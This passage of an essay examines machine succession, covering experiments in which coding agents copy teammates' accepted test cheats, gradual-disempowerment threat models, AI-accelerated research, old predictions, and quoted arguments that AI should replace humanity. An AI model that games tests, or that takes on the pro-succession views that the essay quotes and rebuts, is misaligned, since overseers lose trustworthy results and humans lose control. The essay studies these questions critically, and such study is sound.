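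But the habit tended not to last. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem cheated on it. A habit that disappears with the next task cannot build up over many generations. It might last longer if cheats entered a shared memory or the training data of later models, but Vaid leaves that question open.

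The experiments covered only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. This supports Boudry and Friederich, because it suggests that developers can breed a model that doesn't copy its teammates' cheating. But a firm that tests each of its agents alone could easily miss how they behave as a team.

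### What happens when institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with human institutions instead of the evolution of machines. It asks why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions need people to function. If they came to rely on machines instead, humans could lose influence, which the paper calls gradual disempowerment.

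In the United States, about 60% of national income has long gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms supply coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If machines did the work, people would lose those wages, and unless they found another source of income, firms would have less reason to supply what they want.

States need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue can be less attentive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders, and human police sometimes refuse. Machines could supply the revenue and do the policing.

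Cultures depend on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it would tend to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep an ideology going among themselves, it could do much more harm without dying out.

One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would replace people's economic problem with a political one, because they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

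Humans could be disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, which unlike the relative kind would be obvious to everybody, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how that might happen. Delegating decisions weakens people's ability to make them, which makes it harder to challenge the machines and more sensible to delegate again. But people can relearn lost skills if they have time and records to learn from, so this explains why recovery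 would be difficult but not why it would be impossible.

The process also takes time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or political unrest, and either might halt the construction of data centres long before machines could run a country.

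### Owners and voters

People would still own the machines and have votes even if nobody needed their labour. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in the army, but many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could formally keep these powers even as the powers lost their effect. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Shareholders could still overrule an AI that ran their company, but those who did would lose money to rivals who did not overrule theirs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises a similar worry that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output drifted away from human values.

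The examples of pensioners and Norway are less reassuring than they look. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. No state has yet been able to do without its people entirely, so there is no direct evidence of how one would treat them, though Kulveit and colleagues argue plausibly that it would treat them worse.

Ownership might also protect only the owners and leave everyone else without influence, which was the danger behind Butler's joke about the Rothschilds.

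### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reason to expect that people will keep some work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. In the time it takes to teach one lesson, the AI system could draft ten contracts, but the person could draft only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in teaching. If the person teaches a lesson in exchange for five contracts, both sides gain.

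This shows that trade would be worthwhile, but not that the person could live on the proceeds. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work often no longer paid for their feed. If the AI system rents for $1 an hour and gives a lesson in six minutes, the lesson costs 10 cents. A human teacher who takes an hour to give the same lesson can charge no more than 10 cents for it. If computers are so scarce that the AI system costs $1,000 an hour, the teacher can charge up to $100. So whether comparative advantage protects people's living standards depends on how cheap and plentiful the machines become.

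Some pupils will pay extra for a human teacher if they have an income themselves. Wages could also rise for years, and workers could reasonably conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first but collapse before machines can do everything.

### Willing servants

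The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks people already do plenty for the machines. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, he imagines how a fairly dim AI might plan to use humanity. It would convince people that the machines were serving them, then get them to build power stations and advanced chips, mine rare minerals, and put monitors everywhere. Stock points out that people are doing this now, with great enthusiasm, even though they would object that they could never fall for it. A superintelligence would therefore have no need to enslave them.

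This argument updates Butler's example of the stokers and coal miners, and it has the same weakness, since tending a machine is different from obeying it. A better test of who is in charge is whether people could stop once the work no longer benefited them. The market example suggests that stopping might be hard, because any firm that stopped alone would lose ground to the others. But the obstacle would then be competition among people, which governments have sometimes restrained.

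Stock's picture is also more hopeful than that of Kulveit and colleagues in one respect, because servants who are hard to replace can bargain. As long as machines need human engineers and miners, those people have some power over what happens. Stock imagines how this power might end if people and AI spend the next hundred years building robots that can do everything humans now do, and putting AI in charge of transport, commerce and energy. An AI that had tired of people could then switch itself off, and the world would go dark.

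He does not expect this to happen. He thinks AI would have little reason to compete for the Earth, because the cold vacuum of space would suit it better. The scenario closely resembles *The Machine Stops*, except that Forster's Machine fails by accident. In both cases, people could have protected themselves by keeping another way to supply their needs, even if that was slightly less efficient.

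## Which of the early predictions have come true by 2026?

Stock's scenario requires robots that can do everything people now do, and nobody has built them. But many earlier predictions about machines have come true, a few sooner than predicted. The table lists the main ones and several that failed.

| Prediction | Author | Date given | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines calculate more reliably than people | Butler, 1872 | Already true | True, and now extends to research mathematics |
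| Machines hear, and speak a language as intricate as ours | Butler, 1872 | None | True |
| Machines cope with the unforeseen | Butler, 1872 | Given 100,000 years | Partly true |
| Machines make machines without help | Butler, 1863 | Remote | True of some steps in a few factories |
| Machines feed and repair themselves | Eliot, 1879 | None | Mostly false |
| A machine's typed answers are very hard to tell from a person's | Turing, 1951 | 2000 | True by 2025, in five-minute tests |
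| Machines can do any work a man can do | Herbert Simon, 1965 | 1985 | False |
| A machine far surpasses people in all intellectual activities | Good, 1965 | 2000 | False, though true of some activities |
| A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | Hans Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | True, on his estimate of the brain |
| A $1,000 computer matches it | Moravec, 1988 | 2030 | True by about 2018, on the same estimate |
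| Superhuman intelligence arrives, and the human era ends soon after | Vernor Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet |
| A $4,000 computer matches the brain's computing power | Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 2019 | False, on his estimate of the brain |
| Machines routinely pass as human in typed conversation | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | True in short tests |
| Life expectancy passes 100 | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2019 | False |

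Nearly all the predictions that have come true are about what machines can do. Only Vinge gave a date for succession itself, and his prediction is still open.

### Butler's guesses

The Erewhonian professor expected machines to do their own hearing one day and to develop "a speech as intricate as our own". He had noticed that a railway engine could hear another engine's whistle only through its driver's ears. People now talk aloud to AI models and get spoken answers. The professor did not foresee that machines would have little use for sound among themselves, since computers can exchange data by cable or radio.

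Butler's remark that "sum-engines" never drop a figure hardly counts as a prediction, because mechanical calculators were already on sale in 1872. He thought of calculation as a narrow skill at which machines beat tired clerks, and did not suggest that it might develop into the ability to prove theorems.

The professor thought people kept a real advantage over machines in emergencies, and that advantage has shrunk. OpenAI uses AI agents to monitor the training of new models. This job mostly means noticing when something has gone wrong, and the agents succeed at it without help 79% of the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents do this without a separate device for each fault, such as the governors and buffers that Victorian engineers built.

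Machines can still fail when a problem takes an unfamiliar form. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and driverless Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm. The engineers had not foreseen hundreds of lights failing at once, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

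Butler misjudged the pace of machine progress. He expected machines to overtake people "in the course of ages", and the professor allowed 100,000 years for machines to get better at dealing with emergencies. Machines have come a good part of the way in 154 years. Butler's main guide was biological evolution, which is slow, although he had argued that machines change much faster than animals do.

### Turing and conversation

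In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a person was answering. He had been more exact a year earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicting that after five minutes of questions an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine, which would need to store about 10^9 binary digits.

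No machine could pass the Turing test in 2000. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported the first convincing success in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, playing the same character, 56% of the time, about as often as they chose the real people. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

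Turing's prediction took 74 years to come true, rather than the 49 he had allowed. His storage estimate was much further off. The version of Llama in the test contains 405 billion numbers of 16 binary digits each, which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, or 6,500 times his figure.

Passing this test was less of a landmark than people had expected, and being able to talk like a person gave machines no particular power over people. GPT-4.5 did better when it played a shy young person who used slang, so it succeeded partly by seeming less knowledgeable. Turing had foreseen that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life changed little when machines passed the popular version of the test.

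Machines might still fail a harder test. In a radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked Turing how long it would be before a machine stood any chance of passing with no questions barred. Turing said at least 100 years. A five-minute conversation with a stranger doesn't meet that standard, because the judge can't set a long task or come back the next day.

### How much computing does a brain do?

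Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988) he started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because programmers had already written software that did similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. He calculated that a computer would need about 10^9 calculations a second to match it. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec settled on 10,000 as a compromise, which gave

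10^9 × 10^4 = 10^13 calculations a second.

The compromise has a limited effect on the predicted date, even though it looks arbitrary. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about seven years, because a tenfold drop in cost takes a little over three halvings.

Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10^13 calculations a second by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s. In 2018 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, that does about 1.3 × 10^13 calculations a second and cost roughly $1,200. A buyer could have built a whole computer around it for about $1,000 in 1988 dollars, 12 years before Moravec expected.

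Kurzweil's estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was much higher. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections per cell and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $4,000 to buy that much computing by 2019. Even if we adjust for inflation and count only fast, low-precision arithmetic, that money would have bought about a fortieth as much then.

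But the computers sold in 2018 with the power Moravec specified did not have minds. Turing had identified the reason in 1951, when he said nobody would know what to write in the program. Companies have since learned to produce suitable programs by training, but training takes far more computing than running the trained program. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. At Moravec's figure of 10^13 calculations a second, that would have taken about 120,000 years. His figure may be about right for running a machine that has already learned, but it doesn't show how much computing the training needs.

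Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, relied on the same trend in hardware. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The 30 years ended in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, so he could still be right.

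### Machines that improve machines

Good expected machines to design better machines, and AI companies now use their models for a growing share of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much worse at some kinds of work, such as writing software to run finished models, where they succeeded only 25% of the time. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

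Some of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers give to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning about this possibility. If researchers stop giving agents the jobs that agents usually fail, the success rate goes up even if the agents stay the same.

Most of the ideas have come from people. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

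Models may already be better than people at one part of research, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same separate agent wrote the code for all of them. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached that standard with about 43% as much computing, at roughly a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt.

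With only eight problems, the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The speed of improvement is even less certain because it depends on the measure. The best models' advantage in computing saved has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, while their advantage in final scores has kept doubling every 14.6 months. The problems were also given in advance, so the test didn't measure the ability to choose a good one, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

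Overall progress has sped up at Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, though people still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

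Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which could be consistent with the company moving only twice as fast. Suppose half the time it takes to develop a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. Development then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is only 1.85 times as fast. METR treated the staff's estimates as very weak evidence because people made them quickly in informal polls.

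Readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might also have come from training models to reason at length, rather than from AI agents. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this kind of training, and that agents then were too weak to have helped much. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part at first, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two explanations differ mainly over what has kept the pace up since.

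There is a similar disagreement about OpenAI's data. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

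*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for this other than the beginning of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it benefited from two years of ordinary human research at once. The data can't rule this out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025 even though their loss hardly changed.

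In an October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant overall acceleration of its research. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human involvement, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Google's index of 92 tests had been rising by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% faster pace was not a statistically significant change. A few months of data would probably not be enough to detect a real speed-up of that size, so the result contradicts METR's less than it first appears to.

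Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The company had released more models since the October report, so he and the report could both be right. But the report gave figures, and Kavukcuoglu's company wanted to show it was catching up with its rivals.

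### What machines still need from people

In 2026 machines cannot keep themselves running without people. A robot vacuum cleaner can drive back to its charger when its battery runs low, which is a small version of Eliot's self-feeding machine, but people run the power station that supplies the electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total and equal to the output of about 47 power stations of 1,000 megawatts each, running continuously.

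Eliot's narrator was right that machines would need less tending, though they still need some. In 1913 about 1.1 million British miners dug some 290 million tonnes of coal, or roughly 260 tonnes each. In Wyoming in 2022, about 5,000 miners dug more than 200 million tonnes, or over 40,000 tonnes each. Wyoming's coal is much easier to dig because it lies close to the surface, but bigger machines account for a lot of the difference. This sort of evidence would have helped the Erewhonian professor's argument more than the size of his "army of servants".

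Repair, too, is only partly automated. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Software can work around a broken chip, but a technician still has to replace it.

Making the chips is probably the hardest job for machines to take over. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on them. The newest type weighs about 150 tonnes, travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to install. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make robots since 2001, and can reportedly leave them unsupervised for up to 30 days. That is close to what Butler imagined, except that the robots' chips, metal and electricity all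 come from places where people work.

People also decide how much to build. Mathur reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Its directors could reduce that sum and its AI models could not prevent it, though the company would probably lose ground to rivals.

The professor imagined machines vanishing overnight. If people vanished instead, most AI systems would stop when the electricity grids failed, probably within days or weeks. In 2026, machines depend on people at least as much as people depend on machines. Machines could therefore surpass people at nearly all intellectual work and still be unable to replace them, unless they persuaded or paid people to keep doing the physical work.

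### Are the successes picked in hindsight?

Butler is famous partly because machines turned out to be important. Victorian newspapers printed many predictions, and people don't reread the ones that came to nothing. His letter also suggested that watches would drive clocks to extinction, but clocks are still common. Most of his predictions have no date, so those that haven't come true by 2026 can't be counted as definite failures.

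The nine dated predictions in the table give a fairer test. Three came true on time or early, including Moravec's two hardware forecasts. Five failed, and Vinge's is still open. The failures include Simon's prediction in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, although he was a founder of AI research and later won a Nobel Prize. The computer scientists mostly allowed too little time, unlike Butler, who allowed far too much.

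Kurzweil's record looks good or bad depending on which predictions one counts, even within a single chapter. He wrote in 1999 that by 2019 there would be widespread but not rigorous reports of computers passing Turing's test. Such reports did appear, most famously in 2014, when a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of its judges that it was human. In the same chapter he wrote that by 2019 computers would be mostly invisible and would project images onto people's retinas, which was not how most people used computers in 2019.

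This should lower confidence in dates for superintelligence, including recent ones. According to iXBT, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that AI would begin fully improving itself within three to 12 months. Anyone can check that prediction in October 2027. But selective memory of predictions doesn't change what machines do now, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is equally impressive whether or not anyone predicted it.

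### The record of doom

Another reason to doubt the predictions is that people have expected other technologies to end civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, with AI as the latest. It dates the first such popular fear to the years after the First World War, when writers widely expected new weapons to destroy civilisation, but civilisation has survived. Butler's letter came half a century earlier but never caught on with the public, so it is consistent with that date.

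The record of failed forecasts is a good reason to be suspicious, especially of how such fears spread, but it is limited evidence about any one forecast. If a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to record it, so the record would contain only failed forecasts however dangerous technology was. This doesn't excuse the failed forecasts of milder disasters, such as mass starvation, which would have left survivors to record them.

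Some forecasts may also have failed because people acted on them. Palladium mentions that fear of modern weapons helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building. The treaty did not prevent the next war, but later agreements have been more effective. After chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer is now recovering.

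Even a long run of failures leaves some risk. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen n times in a row and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2). After ten failed forecasts of doom, the chance that the eleventh comes true would be 1/12, or about 8%. After 100, it would be about 1%. The rule assumes that the cases are alike, and Palladium itself accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

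Machine succession also differs from the other technologies on the list, which were supposed to kill people by explosion, poison, heat or hunger. Butler expected people to survive and eat well. We can therefore learn very little from a failed famine forecast about whether people will still be making the important decisions in a century.

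## Would it be bad if machines succeeded us?

In *Erewhon*, some of the professor's countrymen are content for machines to succeed humanity, but he disagrees. They argue that slaves are "tolerably happy if they have good masters" and that machines would provide better food and clothing at lower prices. They add that the change is at least ten thousand years away, and that most people do not mind other beings having a more glorious future. In their view, people may end up ranking below the machines but will be "infinitely better off", so it would be foolish to refuse just because the machines gain more.

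People often accept bargains like this, for example when they take a well-paid job that makes the owner even richer. But this bargain holds only while man remains "in any way profitable to the machines", so it offers him nothing once they can do without him.

The professor doesn't mention the condition and says only that he shrinks with horror from believing that another race could surpass his own. He is equally horrified by the idea that his ancestors were not human, and would lose all self-respect if he believed this of even one who lived a million years ago. Butler accepted Darwin's theory and presumably expected readers to see the joke. The professor also contradicts his own argument for conscious machines, which relied on people being descended from things that had no consciousness.

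A better reason to oppose machine successors must not also imply that descending from apes is shameful. Several reasons might do this, but the case for succession is also stronger than the one the professor rejected.

### Mind children

Moravec called his book *Mind Children* because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he wrote that he had cheerfully concluded that humanity was "in its last century". He expected machines to take over their own design and construction, and then to no longer need human society. Moravec thought people could hope that machines would outlive and perhaps surpass them, as parents hope their children will.

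Richard Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from rewards, takes a similar view. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the journalist David A. Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on people in AI whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". In an excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

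Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: no single authority decides how the world should be run, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. The last reason is the premise that control follows ability, which still needs a better defence. Even if succession is inevitable, we would have reason to prepare for it but not to be pleased about it.

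The comparison with children is more persuasive, but it doesn't support Sutton's answer to Price. Most parents would not want a button to turn off a disobedient child, but they would try to stop a child who was about to kill the rest of the family.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a thing's descendant as a later thing that it causes, that resembles it, and that tends to cause similar things in turn. This can happen without genes. A novel is a descendant of its author, and even a pebble that someone kicks into other pebbles has descendants, though the line soon ends. AIs easily qualify because they inherit a great deal of human culture. Hanson adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones.

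This may explain why parents love their children, but not why people ought to feel the same about everything that meets the definition. A reader replied to Hanson that people care about particular people and about humanity, but rarely about descendants as such. Machines that took the place of human children would also do badly on Hanson's own test, because he says the descendants most worth indulging include those who do least harm to other descendants.

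Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, makes the more modest claim that creating such beings could add meaning to people's lives, partly because human-like lives would continue after our own. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had argued that many activities would lose their point if people knew that humanity would die out soon after them. Few people, for example, would start looking for a cancer cure that might take 50 years to find. Artificial offspring might therefore comfort a species that was dying out anyway, like the last two humans in Campbell's story, but that doesn't give a healthy species a reason to make way for them.

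### Shiller's argument for dying out

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should let machines replace them. He begins by assuming that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that they will be able to leave out human defects. Evolution shaped people to survive, not to be happy, so they age, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly.

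Shiller's main principle is that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires a comparatively small sacrifice, even if it changes who those future people are. He includes the last clause because of a well-known puzzle. Energy policy affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. A better policy would not have made people born into a ruined climate a century later better off, because they would never have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small benefit, it is hard to explain why there is no similar reason to make it much better for a small sacrifice.

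Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people with an average well-being of 60 out of 100, or 50 billion artificial beings, who need no farmland, with an average of 90. The artificial population has 7.5 times as much total well-being and a higher average, so the argument works whether one judges a population by its total well-being or its average.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. He replies that designers could include the right amount of both, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount by luck. The second is that medicine might improve people instead. He thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that improved people would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings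 could vary far more, and that a "token number" of people could live on in small communities.

He doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced to give up having children. Each generation could simply be smaller than the last, with its artificial offspring for company. This is more humane than Sutton's answer to Price, but it may not lead to extinction. If 99% of people had no children, but the other 1%, about 80 million people, and their descendants had three per couple, that group would grow by half each generation. There would be more than eight billion people again after 12 generations, or roughly 360 years. Humanity would die out only if almost everyone agreed, or if someone pressured those who refused.

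The phrase "comparatively low" is also a problem. Giving up children and grandchildren would be a very large sacrifice for many people. It counts as low only when compared with a utopia that might last millions of years, and almost any sacrifice would count as low by that standard. Shiller rules out force, but the principle doesn't explain why a large enough benefit wouldn't justify it.

Shiller recognises that many readers will reject his conclusion, and accepts that they can treat the argument as a reason to doubt one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever know we had made one, hold that people owe little to future generations, or say that humanity has irreplaceable value. He finds the last answer hard to defend because he can't identify anything valuable in humans, apart from being natural, that artificial beings would have to lack.

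### Whose side are you on?

Someone can value a thing without thinking it has better qualities than anything else. Parents offered a healthier and more cheerful baby in exchange for their own would refuse, without needing to believe that theirs was the best baby available.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar attitude to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He thought that importance has to be importance to someone, so he claimed that humans matter to humans, not that they are the most important beings in the universe. He imagined benevolent and well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If a human agreed with them, he thought, the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?" The journalist Sigal Samuel reaches much the same conclusion, that "we're valuable to us", in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to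 replace humanity* (2026).

This is more convincing than the professor's horror, because people can be loyal to humanity without minding that their distant ancestors weren't human, just as they can be loyal to a country that didn't exist a thousand years ago.

The usual reply is that this is speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species that resembles racism. Shiller makes this charge in his conclusion, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made it against Elon Musk in 2015. According to Vox, Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed.

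The charge is fair against someone who would torture a conscious machine because it wasn't human. It is much weaker against someone who only refuses to be replaced. Parents may leave their house to their own children without checking whether the neighbours' children would enjoy it more, though they may not harm the neighbours. The biologist Michael Levin, quoted on the website Extinction Bounties, wants people to ask "what kind of beings deserve to inherit the future", but people don't usually leave an inheritance to whoever deserves it most. And until someone creates the successors, refusing to be replaced by them wrongs nobody.

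Partiality has limits as a defence, though. It gives people who sincerely side with the aliens no reason to change sides, and it doesn't settle who belongs to "us". In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel names four possible long-term futures after Nietzsche, Turing, the theologian Teilhard de Chardin and Shakespeare, and finds only Shakespeare's "not obviously horrible". Many people would agree. But as Sigal Samuel points out, humans have always been changing, and even the food that farming brought changed the shape of our jaws. She thinks humanists need to say which further changes they would accept, and that so far they have no compelling answer.

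### Successors that feel nothing

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, says people should aim to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond them that they would want it to take over. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he described consciousness as a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it for now, but an AI might carry it much further and feel bliss that people can't imagine. So a worthy successor must at least be conscious and able to spread consciousness more widely than people can. He also wants it to carry on what he calls "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like the spark of life.

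The requirement of consciousness matters a great deal because, on Faggella's account, machines without it would have put out the flame, however clever they were. George Eliot's narrator imagined a planet of busy machines with nobody there to enjoy it. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compared a society like that to a Disneyland without children.

Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Shiller argues that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, and the resulting creature behaves as we do because of similar processes, we should probably conclude that it feels as we do. We reason this way about animals, which don't learn their reactions to pain from us. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing about feelings, so what they write about their own feelings is much weaker evidence than an animal's behavior. To apply Shiller's argument to them, researchers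 would have to know that the underlying processes were similar too.

Anyone who wants a worthy successor to humanity has a very strong reason to wait until we know more about which machines would be conscious. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, a thousand years of research would use up only one part in 500,000 of that time. This reason applies even to people who might be willing to risk replacing humanity with machines that aren't conscious. Suppose a world of successors would be worth ten times as much as a human one if they were conscious, and nothing if they weren't. Replacing humanity now would then seem better than never replacing it if the chance that they were conscious was above 10%, but waiting could be better still.

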